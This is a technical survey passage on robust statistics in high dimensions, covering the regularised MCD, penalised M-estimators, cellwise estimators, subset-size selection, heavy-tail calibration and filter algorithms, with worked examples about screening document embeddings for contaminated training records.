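A slice of 1,000 documents with 768-dimensional embeddings has 1.3 records per dimension. At that ratio, an affine equivariant scatter estimator can have a breakdown point of at most 11.6 percent, so no such estimator can guarantee anything if 20 percent of the documents are bad. The main methods statisticians have developed for this kind of data give up exact affine equivariance.

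### What goes wrong when p is close to n

The covariance matrix of h records has at most h − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. If h is no larger than the number of dimensions p, the determinant is therefore zero for every subset of h records, clean or contaminated, and cannot be used to rank them. This is why Hubert and colleagues require more than two records per dimension when h is about half the total number of records.

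The search for a good subset fails even before that point. Suppose the embeddings of the 1,000 documents are normal and h = 884, the most resistant choice. The squared distances of the 884 records in a subset average exactly 768 and cannot exceed 883, because these same records determine the covariance matrix. A clean record outside the subset has an average squared distance of about 5,960. A C-step keeps the 884 nearest records, so it keeps the ones it started with, including any bad ones, since the limit of 883 applies to them too. With 100 records in 20 dimensions and h = 60, the averages are 20 inside the subset and 32 outside, so C-steps can still exchange records.

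One way around the problem is to reduce the dimension first, as ROBPCA does. It finds a small number q of robust principal components, the directions in which the bulk of the data varies most, and measures distances within the subspace they span. Because the scatter matrix it implies for the original coordinates has p − q zero eigenvalues, and therefore no inverse, ROBPCA also scores each record by its distance from the subspace.

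### The regularised MCD

The minimum regularised covariance determinant keeps all p coordinates. It selects the subset H of h records that minimises

det( ρT + (1 − ρ)S_H ),

where S_H is the covariance matrix of the subset, T is a fixed target matrix and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the shrinkage weight. All eigenvalues of T are positive, so the combined matrix has an inverse even when n is smaller than p. Hubert and colleagues mention two possible targets. One is the identity matrix, which treats the coordinates as uncorrelated with equal variances. The other gives every pair of coordinates the same correlation, which the user estimates robustly from all the data.

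The algorithm resembles the deterministic MCD, which first standardises each coordinate with its median and a robust measure of spread. The deterministic MCD then computes six quick scatter estimates, including the correlation matrix of the ranks, the covariance matrix of the records after scaling each to length 1, and the covariance matrix of the half of the records closest to the centre. Each estimate gives a starting subset, which C-steps then improve.

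The C-steps need only one change, which is to compute distances with the combined matrix. Write K₁ and K₂ for the combined matrices before and after a step. The new subset contains the h smallest distances, so trace(K₁⁻¹S₂) cannot exceed trace(K₁⁻¹S₁). The target contributes the same amount to both sides, which gives

trace(K₁⁻¹K₂) ≤ trace(K₁⁻¹K₁) = p.

From here the proof for the ordinary MCD applies unchanged, and the determinant never rises.

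One drawback is a loss of equivariance. Standardising the coordinates removes the effect of changes in their units, but a fixed target does not change with the data under an arbitrary linear transformation, so the list of suspected records can depend on the choice of axes. This dependence is hard to justify for embeddings, though it may be small.

Shrinkage also biases the scatter matrix, and the bias is worst in directions where the clean data vary little. The document with two contradictory quality scores, for example, lay 21 standard deviations from the centre in a direction where clean documents have a variance of only 0.01. Shrinking toward the identity with ρ = 0.1 raises that variance to 0.109 and reduces the document's distance to 6.4. With ρ = 0.5 the distance is 3.0, barely above the cutoff of 2.7. An equal-correlation target would avoid the loss here because it would already contain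 the correlation of 0.99. With hundreds of coordinates, a single shared correlation is unlikely to capture all such directions.

Hubert and colleagues report that the method performs well in simulations even with 1,000 dimensions. These simulations do not establish its maximum bias at 20 percent contamination.

### Penalised M-estimators and a breakdown point of 1

M-estimators of scatter remain easy to compute in high dimensions, but their breakdown point is at most 1/(p + 1). Tyler and Yi (2020), in *Breakdown points of penalized and hybrid M-estimators of covariance*, show that adding a penalty removes this limit. For data centred at zero, one of their estimators solves

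Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ u(sᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + ηI, with sᵢ = xᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ xᵢ,

where I is the identity matrix and η > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. As before, ψ(s) = s·u(s) measures a record's influence. Let κ be its upper limit. If κ is less than 1, all eigenvalues of the solution lie between η and η/(1 − κ), whatever the data.

The lower bound follows from the equation, because the first term on the right cannot be negative. For the upper bound, let λ be the largest eigenvalue of Σ. The average over the records adds at most κλ in any direction, so λ ≤ κλ + η, which rearranges to λ ≤ η/(1 − κ). The estimator has a breakdown point of 1 by the formal definition.

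The same bounds show that the estimator can meet this guarantee and still be inaccurate. With κ = 0.5, no estimated variance can be more than twice another, even if the clean data vary a hundred times more in one direction than in another. A second version of the estimator gives the identity matrix weight γ and the average over the records weight 1 − γ, which allows a larger κ if κ < 1/(1 − γ). An unpenalised M-estimator needs κ above p, the number of dimensions. With κ = 769 in 768 dimensions, the proof requires γ to exceed 0.9987, so the identity matrix gets nearly all the weight.

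Tyler and Yi also propose hybrid estimators, which subtract the identity part after solving the equation. If the data are centred at an estimated location, a hybrid has the breakdown point of that location estimate, which is one half for the spatial median. The iteration converges to a unique solution from any starting point, so it needs no random draws. The spatial sign covariance matrix, at one extreme of the family, is the average of the products xxᵀ after each centred record x is scaled to length 1.

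Duplicates can badly distort the spatial sign covariance matrix. For clean data with a known centre and equal variance in all p dimensions, the matrix has the value 1/p in every direction. If 20 percent of the records are then replaced by copies of one page, the value in the direction of that page becomes 1 + 0.25p times the value in any other direction, or 193 times at p = 768. If the page lies at the ordinary distance of 27.7 from the centre, the distorted matrix gives its copies a distance of only 2.0, so they look more typical than the clean records.

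Tyler and Yi give no simulated errors for the hybrids. They write that simulations were under way and that the effect of the tuning parameter on robustness needs further study.

### When single coordinates are bad

All the estimators so far assume that most records are entirely clean. *Propagation of Outliers in Multivariate Data* (Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues, 2009) studied the contamination of single coordinates, which Agostinelli and colleagues later simulated. If each coordinate is bad with probability δ, independently of the others, a record with p coordinates is clean with probability (1 − δ)^p. This probability falls to one half at δ = 3.4 percent for p = 20, and at δ = 0.09 percent for p = 768.

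Affine equivariant estimators can therefore break down even when each column is almost entirely clean. Suppose we add the sum of a record's coordinates to each of its coordinates. One enormous value then makes every coordinate of its record enormous. If more than half the records contain such a value, more than half the transformed data is bad in every coordinate, and an estimator such as the MCD breaks down. Because the estimator is equivariant, it must also break down on the original data.

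Alqallaf and colleagues illustrate this with 100 records of 15 coordinates, or 6.7 records per dimension. They added a constant to 15 percent of the values, which altered at least one value in more than 90 percent of the records. As they raised the constant to 100, the errors of the MVE and MCD locations kept growing, while the coordinate medians hardly moved. Their Stahel–Donoho program crashed once the constant exceeded 7.

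Coordinate medians give no protection against hidden outliers. As a compromise, Alqallaf and colleagues suggest applying equivariant methods to small groups of columns and combining the results. Larger groups reveal more hidden outliers but let a single bad value spoil more of the data.

Later methods handle bad cells (single coordinates of a record) and bad whole records at once. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Covariance in High Dimensions* (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2026) introduces an estimator called cellRCov. It standardises the columns and fits a low-dimensional subspace, limiting the influence of each cell and each record. It then applies the MCD to the records' positions within the subspace. For the residuals, which are what the subspace leaves unexplained, it computes a covariance matrix that gives less weight to suspicious cells and records. It shrinks this matrix towards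 its own diagonal, with the shrinkage weight chosen by cross-validation. The final estimate is the sum of the covariance matrices from the subspace and the residuals. An earlier cellwise version of the MCD is practical only up to about 20 dimensions, whereas cellRCov needs not much more computation than an ordinary covariance matrix.

In this study, Centofanti and colleagues generated data sets of 100 records with 30, 60 or 120 coordinates, or 3.3, 1.7 and 0.8 records per dimension. In separate runs they corrupted 20 percent of the cells, 20 percent of the records, or 10 percent of each, with 200 data sets per setting. They measured error with the scatter loss that Maronna and Yohai used, adapted to correlated data. The regularised MCD failed when cells were bad, as the model predicts, because corrupting 20 percent of the cells leaves only about one record in a thousand clean even with 30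 coordinates. The cellwise MCD deteriorated when 20 percent of the records were bad. Only cellRCov performed satisfactorily in all three settings, and it did so at all three ratios. The study reports curves of average loss, which support this ranking better than any particular error rate. The curves sometimes peak when the bad values lie only two or three units out, near the point where the method starts to reject them.

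Their real-data example, 115 electrical resistance curves from spot welding with 750 measurements each, is harder to interpret. Molten metal had escaped in 70 of the welds. Centofanti and colleagues ranked the curves by robust distance and calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen bad weld ranks above a randomly chosen good one. The AUC was 0.981 for the cellwise method, cellRCov, 0.774 for the regularised MCD, and 0.878 for a regularised covariance matrix with no robustness. Since 61 percent of the records were bad, no guarantee for whole-record contamination applied to any of these methods. The defects affected only parts of the curves, which probably explains why cellRCov could still use the rest.

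The cellwise model suits training data represented as a table of features, such as each document's scores from separate classifiers. cellRCov also accepts missing values, and Centofanti and colleagues obtained similar results with 20 percent of the cells missing.

Cellwise methods are a poor fit for embeddings of whole documents. Each coordinate of an embedding mixes many features of the text, so the damage from poisoning rarely stays within one coordinate. Centofanti and colleagues apply the ordinary MCD to positions in their fitted subspace for a similar reason, since one bad cell in the original table no longer corresponds to one bad coordinate there. A poisoned document is therefore better treated as a bad record, for which a cellwise method offers no special advantage.

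### Choosing h without knowing the contamination fraction

The regularised MCD, like the ordinary one, requires the user to choose h, the number of records in the subset used for estimation. A poor choice can make the scatter estimate much less accurate. Li and Jin (2026), in *Initial Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, simulated 2,000 records in 200 dimensions, with 30 percent of the records in a tight cluster. With h = 0.75n, which forces at least 100 bad records into the subset, the average scatter loss was about 10,560. With h near 0.5n, it was 124.

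Heng, Shen and Lange (2024), in *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem*, choose h by resampling. For each candidate h, their program does the following:

1. It draws two bootstrap samples, each made by sampling n records with replacement.
2. It finds the best subset of size h in each sample and uses its mean and covariance matrix to label the h nearest original records as good and the rest as bad.
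3. It calculates the share of records that receive different labels and divides it by the share expected from two random labellings.

The program repeats this for many pairs, typically 50, and looks for the h with the least disagreement, because the right h should separate the same records each time.

Masking can make this procedure miss outliers. If some outliers are extremely far away and others only moderately far, a split that removes only the extreme ones is also stable. Heng and colleagues therefore also measure the distance between the two normal distributions fitted to the bootstrap samples. This distance rises sharply once extreme outliers enter the subsets.

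They illustrate the combined measure with 400 records in 40 dimensions, or ten records per dimension. It found the correct h with 5 percent and with 20 percent outliers. With 25 percent outliers, it selected 72.5 percent of the records instead of 75 percent. With 35 percent, half of them moderate and half extreme, it selected h = 0.825n, which left half of the outliers in the subset. Removing the most distant 20 percent of the records first and repeating the procedure gave a better result, but a user has to suspect masking to try this. These individual examples do not show how often the method succeeds with 20 percent outliers.

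Heng and colleagues also analysed 1,096 light spectra of melons, each measured at 256 wavelengths, or 4.3 records per dimension. Their method set aside 192 spectra. Of these, 189 came from one cultivar, and some melons of that cultivar had been measured under different lighting. A standard procedure with a chi-squared cutoff flagged 456 or 496 spectra, depending on the initial h. Heng and colleagues attribute these large numbers to strong correlations between wavelengths, which make the covariance matrix nearly singular. Their method uses only the order of the distances, so it does not need an accurate cutoff.

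Li and Jin's rule, published in November 2026, needs no resampling. For each h, it computes the mean and covariance matrix of the selected subset and uses them to measure the distance to the nearest excluded record. As h grows through the clean data, this distance rises because the remaining records lie further out. Once the subset starts to include a group of outliers, the covariance matrix expands towards them and the distance falls. The rule selects the first h at which the distance is at least as large as at every other candidate within 0.08n of it.

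Li and Jin prove that, with exact MCD subsets, the chosen share of records tends to 1 as n grows if the data are clean. If there is a small amount of contamination at one point, they prove that the chosen share settles near the largest share that excludes that point. These theorems do not directly cover their program, because it approximates the subsets by ranking the records once by Stahel–Donoho outlyingness along random directions.

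All the simulations had ten records per dimension. The rule worked well against distant outliers, keeping on average between 86.7 and 90.1 percent of the records at 10 percent contamination and between 69.8 and 70.1 percent at 30 percent. Li and Jin did not simulate 20 percent contamination. The rule did worse against scattered outliers closer to the clean data. In one setting, with 50 bad records among 500 in 50 dimensions, it kept 488 records on average, including at least 38 of the bad ones.

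A user who cautiously sets h near half the records may not need such a rule to estimate scatter, because the reweighting step already makes up for much of the information this setting discards. In the simulation with 30 percent clustered outliers and 200 dimensions, the rule lowered the loss from 124 with h near half to 95. On clean normal data with the same number of dimensions, it lowered the loss from 11.5 to 10.7. Both gains are small next to the loss of 10,560 from trusting too many records.

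The choice of h matters more for the list of suspect records. Li and Jin compared methods on 2,500 pixels, each with three colour values, and treated the 19.6 percent that showed skin as anomalies.

| Method | Ordinary pixels flagged | Skin pixels missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h near half | 31.5% | 0% |
| h = 0.75n | 14.2% | 20.4% |
| Nearest excluded record | 15.3% | 2.4% |
| Stability method | 9.3% | 99.0% |

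The stability method set aside about 190 pixels, nearly all of them ordinary. It probably found a stable split between common and rare colours, with the skin pixels among the common ones. The nearest-record rule found 479 of the 491 skin pixels but also flagged 307 ordinary ones, so about 40 percent of its flags were wrong. The test had close to 20 percent contamination, but it is weak evidence about embeddings because it had more than 800 records per dimension. Li and Jin note that the covariance matrix becomes hard to invert when p is close to h, and that choosing h in such cases needs further work.

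### Heavy tails look like contamination

Clean data do not have to be normal, and a cutoff based on the normal distribution can flag too many ordinary records. The Student t distribution is a common model for data with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and its tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. Suppose clean records have five coordinates and follow this distribution with ν = 3. Even in an infinitely large sample, the raw MCD with h at half the records, scaled as for normal data, flags about 22 percent of them at the usual cutoff, instead of the 2.5 percent it would flag if they were normal. An analyst could easily mistake these clean data for data with 20 percent contamination.

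Statisticians have worked out the correct scaling and cutoff for t-distributed data in large samples. In October 2026, Cerioli, Perrotta and Torti found in *Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails* that these corrections still flag too many clean records in small samples. With five coordinates, ν = 3 and h near half of n, a cutoff meant to flag 5 percent of clean records flagged 8.5 percent when n was 50, 6.4 percent when n was 100 and 5.3 percent when n was 500.

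Cerioli and colleagues first corrected the size of the scatter matrix, but this changed it by less than 4 percent at n = 50 and left most of the problem. The squared cutoff still had to rise by about 46 percent. They therefore simulated the correction for a grid of sample sizes, dimensions, tail weights and values of h, and smoothed the results into a table. In an example with 330 patches of a grass image, each with three colour values, the correction reduced the number of flagged patches from 23 to 18. About 16 or 17 would be expected by chance.

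The table covers 50 to 500 records with two to eight coordinates, which is enough for a small set of quality scores but too few coordinates for an ordinary embedding. All the simulated samples were clean, so the corrected false-alarm rates apply to uncontaminated data. The user must also supply ν. At 20 percent contamination, distant bad records can make the tails look heavier than they are, and a cutoff set for those heavier tails would let more bad records pass.

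## 2016–2022: algorithms whose error does not grow with dimension

Before 2016, robust estimators of the centre of records with hundreds of coordinates were either fast, with an error that grows with the dimension p, or accurate but infeasible to compute. Kamath quotes Huber complaining in 1997 that the recent high-breakdown techniques seemed impractical even for regression with "a 2000 by 50 matrix or so". From 2016, theoretical computer scientists found algorithms that are both fast and accurate in high dimensions, as long as the clean data satisfy fairly strong assumptions.

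### Medians in many dimensions

Suppose copies of one page make up 20 percent of a slice. The clean embeddings are normal with variance 1 in each of 768 coordinates, and the page's embedding lies one standard deviation above the clean centre in every coordinate. Its distance from the centre is √768, or 27.7. An ordinary clean record is about as far from the centre, so no cutoff on distance would separate the copies from the clean records.

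The copies move the ordinary mean by 0.2 × 27.7 = 5.5. They move the coordinatewise median further, by a Euclidean distance of 8.8, because 20 percent contamination on one side shifts the median of each of the 768 coordinates by 0.32.

The geometric median (also called the spatial median) moves by about 7.2. Each record pulls it with the same force at any distance. Once the median has moved a distance m towards the page, the copies still pull along that line with full force, but a clean record pulls back along it with only about m/√(p + m²) of its force, because most of the distance between the median and that record lies in other directions. The pulls balance when (1 − ε)m/√(p + m²) = ε, which gives m ≈ 7.2.

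Both medians have a breakdown point of one half, but their errors can be large even when the contaminated fraction is well below that. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, state that the worst-case error of both is of order ε√p, even with unlimited records.

Tukey's median, the point whose emptiest half-space holds the most records, avoids the factor √p because it takes every direction into account, including the direction of its own error. Under the mixture model, any half-space whose boundary passes through the clean centre holds at least half of the clean records, or (1 − ε)/2 of all the data. By definition, Tukey's median does at least as well as the clean centre, so every half-space bounded at Tukey's median also holds at least (1 − ε)/2 of the data. This includes the half-space that faces directly away from the clean centre.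 Bad records make up at most a share ε of the data, so the clean records in that half-space make up at least (1 − 3ε)/2. At ε = 20 percent, that is a quarter of the clean records. In any given direction, a quarter of a normal population lies more than 0.67 standard deviations from the centre, so Tukey's median can be at most that far from the centre, whatever the dimension.

The bound disappears at ε = 1/3, where the half-space no longer has to contain any clean records. If the attacker replaces records, the guaranteed clean share is only 1/2 − 2ε. That allows an error of 1.28 at ε = 0.2, and the share reaches zero at ε = 1/4.

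Zhu and colleagues give examples that reach both limits. For additions, the clean records are spread evenly through a ball, and the added records, a third of the data, sit at one distant point. Every half-space containing that point holds at least a third of the data. For any point in the ball, a plane through it and the ball's centre leaves half the ball, also a third of the data, on the side away from the outliers. No point is therefore deeper than the distant one. For replacements, a quarter of the clean records sits at each corner of a square in three-dimensional space, and the attacker moves the records at one corner far out of the square's plane. The four groups now form a tetrahedron in which every point has depth one quarter, so points arbitrarily far away are as deep as points near the square.

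The tetrahedron also shows what goes wrong when p is large relative to n. Any p + 1 records in general position form the corners of a similar shape in p dimensions, and every point inside it has depth 1/(p + 1). Moving a single record is then enough to move the median without limit. With more records, the guarantee improves slowly. The finite-sample bound of Zhu and colleagues uses

ε + C√((p + 1 + ln(1/δ))/n)

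in place of ε, where δ is the probability that the bound fails and C is an unspecified constant. The contamination that the theorem covers is therefore less than one quarter by the size of the second term. If C were 1, the theorem would cover about 15 percent contamination at 100 records per dimension and none at 16 records per dimension.

Computing Tukey's median is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every input unless P equals NP. Diakonikolas and Kane add that the known approximations lose accuracy as the dimension grows.

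### The filter

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), first presented in 2016, gave the first polynomial-time algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension p. Earlier efficient methods tolerated a share of bad records that shrank as a power of 1/p. Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala published another method at the same time, whose error grows only as √(log p).

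The filter is meant to catch bad records that together move the mean far, not every bad record. Moving the mean far takes many bad records in roughly the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction. Bad records that lie in random directions, at the same distance from the mean as ordinary records, may look just like clean ones, but they hardly affect the mean because their errors mostly cancel.

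Suppose a share ε of bad records moves the mean by δ in some direction. Those records then lie δ/ε from the clean centre on average, measured along that direction. They add at least

ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the average squared distance from the clean centre. For the copied page, this is about 154, in a direction where clean data alone would give 1.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Remove records so far from a rough centre, such as the coordinatewise median, that they cannot be clean.
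2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining records, and find the direction v in which their variance is largest (the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix).
3. If the variance along v is close to what clean data would show, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the mean along v. Find a cutoff beyond which there are many more records than clean data would produce, remove or downweight those records, and go back to step 2.

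The stopping rule in step 3 guarantees that the mean is accurate. Let D be the distance between the centres of the clean and the bad records, measured along the direction of the mean's error. Even if the bad records have no spread of their own, the variance in that direction is at least (1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)D². If no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, the mean's error, εD, is at most

√( ε(ε + λ)/(1 − ε) ).

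With 20 percent bad records still in the data, this gives 0.22 for λ = 0 and 0.42 for λ = 0.5. The calculation assumes a large sample and an attacker who only adds records.

Step 4 inevitably removes some clean records. Diakonikolas and Kane choose the cutoff so that at least two thirds of the removed records are bad, so each round brings the data closer to the clean set. Another version considers only the records with the largest distances along v and removes each with probability proportional to its squared distance. A third version reduces the records' weights instead of removing them. Diakonikolas and Kane report that on real data with a constant fraction of poisoned records, randomised removal typically needs only a few rounds.

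### A round of filtering in numbers

In an example dataset of 10,000 records with 100 coordinates each, 9,000 records are clean and normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction. The other 1,000 have the same spread, but their centre is 4 standard deviations away along v. Even someone who knew the clean centre and covariance matrix exactly would flag only about 20 percent of these bad records with the usual distance cutoff of 11.4. This is because the shift raises the average squared distance only from 100 to 116, and the squared cutoff is about 130.

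The bad records move the mean by 0.4 and raise the variance along v from 1 to 2.44. In data this size, sampling noise alone would raise the largest variance to only about 1.2, so the filter finds v almost exactly. If the filter then removes every record more than 3 units from the mean along v, it removes about 771 records, of which 726 are bad. Clean data would have about 27 records that far from the mean.

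The table shows the expected results of this calculation and of the same one with 2,000 bad records. The stopping threshold is 1 + ε ln(1/ε), which is Kamath's form with the unspecified constant set to 1. It equals 1.23 at 10 percent contamination and 1.32 at 20 percent.

| Stage | Clean records | Bad records | Share bad | Error of the mean along v | Variance along v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
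| 10% bad, start | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.40 | 2.44 |
| 10% bad, after round 1 | 8,955 | 274 | 3.0% | 0.09 | 1.16 |
| 20% bad, start | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 0.80 | 3.56 |
| 20% bad, after round 1 | 7,888 | 841 | 9.6% | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| 20% bad, after round 2 | 7,885 | 502 | 6.0% | 0.20 | 1.28 |

The filter stops after one round in the first case and two in the second. In both, the error of the mean falls to a quarter of its original size or less, but about a quarter of the bad records remain. That is acceptable for estimating the centre, but someone using the filter to list poisoned records would miss 274 of them in the first case and 502 in the second.

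The filter can also react to much smaller shares of bad records if they are similar enough. If copies of the page from the earlier example made up 0.1 percent of a million 768-dimensional records, they would move the mean by only 0.03, but they would raise the variance in their direction from 1 to about 1.77. Sampling noise alone would raise it to only about 1.06. This works only if the analyst knows that the clean variance in that direction is 1.

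### What the guarantees assume

The theorems require the clean records to be stable. Diakonikolas and Kane call a set of records (ε, δ)-stable if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the records has a mean within δ of the true centre and a variance within δ²/ε of 1 in every direction. An attacker who deletes up to a fraction ε of the clean records then cannot change the mean or variance of the rest by much. The smallest δ for which the clean records are stable determines the filter's error.

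| Clean data | Error | Records needed | Records needed at ε = 20%, p = 768 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal or lighter tails, known covariance | ε√(log(1/ε)) | p/ε² | 19,200 |
| Known covariance, bounded k-th moments | ε^(1 − 1/k) | p/ε^(2 − 2/k) | 8,600 for k = 4 |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction, otherwise unknown | σ√ε | p/ε | 3,840 |
| Normal, covariance matrix itself unknown and to be estimated | ε log(1/ε) | p²/ε² | 14.7 million |

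All entries leave out constants, and some sample sizes also leave out logarithmic factors. At 20 percent contamination, the formulas for the mean give errors of about 0.25 to 0.45, compared with 5.5 for ε√p.

The third row has a larger error because rare but legitimate records can look like contamination. If a share ε of the clean records lies at a distance of 1/√ε from the rest, it adds only 1 to the variance but moves the true mean by √ε. At ε = 1 percent, these records could be pages on one unusual topic, 10 standard deviations from the rest. Unless an assumption about the clean data rules out such groups, no algorithm can tell whether these records are legitimate or contamination.

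A smaller contamination fraction ε requires more data only because the target error is smaller. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) notes that with fewer than about p/ε² records, even the mean of the clean records alone has an error larger than ε. In a slice of 1,000 documents with 768 uncorrelated coordinates, that mean has an error of about 0.88, so sampling noise would exceed the filter's bias at 20 percent contamination.

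Real embeddings may need fewer records because sampling noise depends on the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. If one direction has variance 50 and the other 767 have variance 1, the effective rank is about 16. The bounds proved for reweighting filters in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) depend on the effective rank instead of p.

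Estimating the covariance matrix is harder than estimating the mean. If the clean records have mean zero, their covariance matrix is the average of the matrices xxᵀ, so a filter can treat each of these matrices as a record. With p = 768, such a record has 295,296 distinct coordinates. The filter also needs a bound on how much the matrices vary, which depends on the unknown covariance matrix. For normal data, Diakonikolas and Kane start from twice the sample covariance matrix. This is an upper bound on the true matrix because bad records can shrink the sample matrix only a little, though they can inflate it a lot. Each estimate then gives a tighter bound for the next.

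The error in the last row of the table is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) − I. When this error is small, half its square is approximately the scatter loss that Maronna and Yohai used. Their experiments had 100 to 400 records in 20 dimensions, whereas p²/ε² at 20 percent contamination is 10,000. The theorem therefore guarantees little at the sample sizes they used to compare estimators.

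The clean covariance matrix matters even when estimating only the mean, because without it a filter cannot tell whether a large variance comes from bad records or is normal for the data. Kamath notes that an algorithm usually does not need the exact value of ε, except in some cases where the covariance matrix is also unknown. An analyst with a set of embeddings typically knows neither ε nor the clean covariance matrix.

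Evidence also suggests that faster computers will not solve this problem. According to Oliveira and colleagues, when the covariance matrix is unknown, filters have an extra error of order √(ε‖Σ‖), where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. Known lower bounds suggest that no efficient algorithm of the statistical-query type, which uses the data only through averages, can improve on this with far fewer than p² records (about 590,000 for p = 768). Diakonikolas and Kane cite a lower bound showing that even when the covariance matrix is known, an efficient algorithm of this type cannot remove the factor √(log(1/ε)) for normal data if the attacker can replace records. At 20 percent contamination that factor is only 1.27.

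### How much contamination these algorithms withstand

Many of the theorems hold only for ε below an unspecified "absolute constant", so it is unclear whether they cover 20 percent contamination. In November 2026, Oliveira and colleagues gave a definite limit for four reweighting methods. Each method needs only one top eigenvector per step and may discount a total share of the records slightly larger than ε. The methods are guaranteed to work if this share is below one third. Earlier work had shown that above one third, an algorithm can settle on weights that give a mean arbitrarily far from the true one. All four methods showed the same threshold in numerical experiments.

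A simple count suggests why the limit is one third. In the worst case, the algorithm removes only clean records and uses up its allowance. The share of bad records among the rest then rises to ε/(1 − ε), which is one half when ε = 1/3. At 20 percent contamination the share is 25 percent, which leaves some margin. The algorithm can also use an approximate eigenvector, since a direction with 90 percent of the largest variance lowers the guaranteed limit only to 32 percent.

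Covariance estimation can use up this margin. Diakonikolas and Kane remove the unknown mean by subtracting the records from each other in pairs. At 20 percent contamination, up to 40 percent of the pairs contain a bad record, so a filter that would work on the records could fail on the pairs.

*Nearly Minimax Robust Estimator of the Mean Vector* (Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan, 2022) describes spectral dimension reduction, a method with a breakdown point of one half. It starts from the geometric median and sets aside records too far from it. It then subtracts the known clean covariance matrix from that of the remaining records. Where the excess variance is small, bad records cannot have moved the mean far, so the method accepts the ordinary mean in those directions. It keeps the roughly 37 percent of directions with the largest excess and repeats the procedure there with all the records. For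 p = 768, the number of directions falls from 768 to 283, 105, 39, 15, 6, 3, 2 and finally 1. In that last direction, a robust one-dimensional estimator such as the median completes the estimate.

The method needs an upper limit on ε but not its exact value. If the data are shifted, rotated or rescaled by the same factor in every coordinate, the estimate changes in the same way, but the method is not affine equivariant. Bateni and colleagues report that it takes about 26 seconds on a laptop for 10,000 records with 1,000 coordinates.

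Their theorem has an explicit constant, but such bounds can be a poor guide to actual errors. For 60 coordinates, 20 percent contamination and unlimited data, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 226 standard deviations. In their simulation with 60 coordinates and a cluster of bad records 15 standard deviations away, the median error levelled off at 0.36.

| Contamination fraction ε | Measured error of spectral dimension reduction, p = 60 | Maximum bias of the median, one coordinate (mixture) |
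| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 1.06 | 0.97 |

The measured errors are only slightly larger than those of the one-dimensional median, probably because all the bad records lie in one direction, which the method leaves until last and then estimates with a median. The cluster was easy to detect, though, and the program was given both ε and the clean covariance matrix. In a harder test, Bateni and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the records with copies of one point at the ordinary distance √p, with ten records per dimension. The error stayed stable as p grew, while the errors of the coordinatewise and geometric medians increased. In a similar test with 100 records and 10 coordinates, an older reweighting method did about as well up to 28 percent contamination but deteriorated sharply beyond that.

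If the analyst knows the covariance matrix only to within a relative error γ, the error bound gains a term of order √(εγ), where ε is the contaminated fraction of the data. With ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, this term is about 0.32, ignoring constant factors, so uncertainty about the covariance matrix can matter as much as the contamination itself.

Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, achieve an error of order σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) in polynomial time, assuming only that the clean data have variance at most σ² in every direction. This is the best possible rate for every ε below one half. Two earlier modifications of the filter also had a breakdown point of one half, but with errors of order σ√ε/(1 − 2ε) and σ√ε/(1 − 2ε)^(3/2). With σ = 1 and constants ignored, the three formulas give 0.58, 0.75 and 0.96 at 20 percent contamination,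 and 5, 35 and 247 at 49 percent.

The improvement is therefore small for someone who expects 20 percent contamination. The sum-of-squares method also requires a lot of computation, because it replaces a polynomial optimisation problem with a very large convex one. For normal data with a known covariance matrix, the running time of Chen and colleagues' algorithm is no longer polynomial as ε approaches one half.

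Restricting the attacker can remove the bias. In the mean-shift model, each bad record has the same normal noise as a clean record but its own arbitrary centre. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) builds on a one-dimensional estimator that gets as close to the true mean as the user wants, given enough data. Its breakdown point is arbitrarily close to one half, and it does not need to know the contamination fraction. The sample size grows as 2^(C/a²), where a is the desired accuracy and C is a constant. If C were 1, an accuracy of 0.3 would require about 2,000 records and an accuracy of 0.1 about 10³⁰. The model excludes exact copies of a page, which have no noise around their common centre.

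### When most records are bad

No estimator that returns a single answer can guarantee a good one once half or more of the data is bad. Suppose only 20 percent of a slice of the data is genuine, and an attacker arranges the rest into four groups of the same size and shape as the genuine one. Nothing in the data then distinguishes the genuine group from the other four.

List-decodable estimation, as Chen and colleagues describe it, only requires the algorithm to return a list of vectors, at least one of which is a good estimate of the mean. In the example with five groups, a list of their five centres would be enough. If a share α of the records is genuine, an attacker can build about 1/α identical groups in this way, so the list needs about 1/α entries to be certain to include the right centre.

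Choosing from the list still requires information from outside the contaminated data. A small set of hand-checked documents could be enough if the candidates lie far apart. Suppose the clean data has variance 1 in every direction and two candidates are 5 standard deviations apart. Along the line between them, the average of 20 checked documents has a standard error of 0.22, so it would almost certainly be closer to the right candidate.

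## 2018–2026: robust statistics used to flag poisoned training examples

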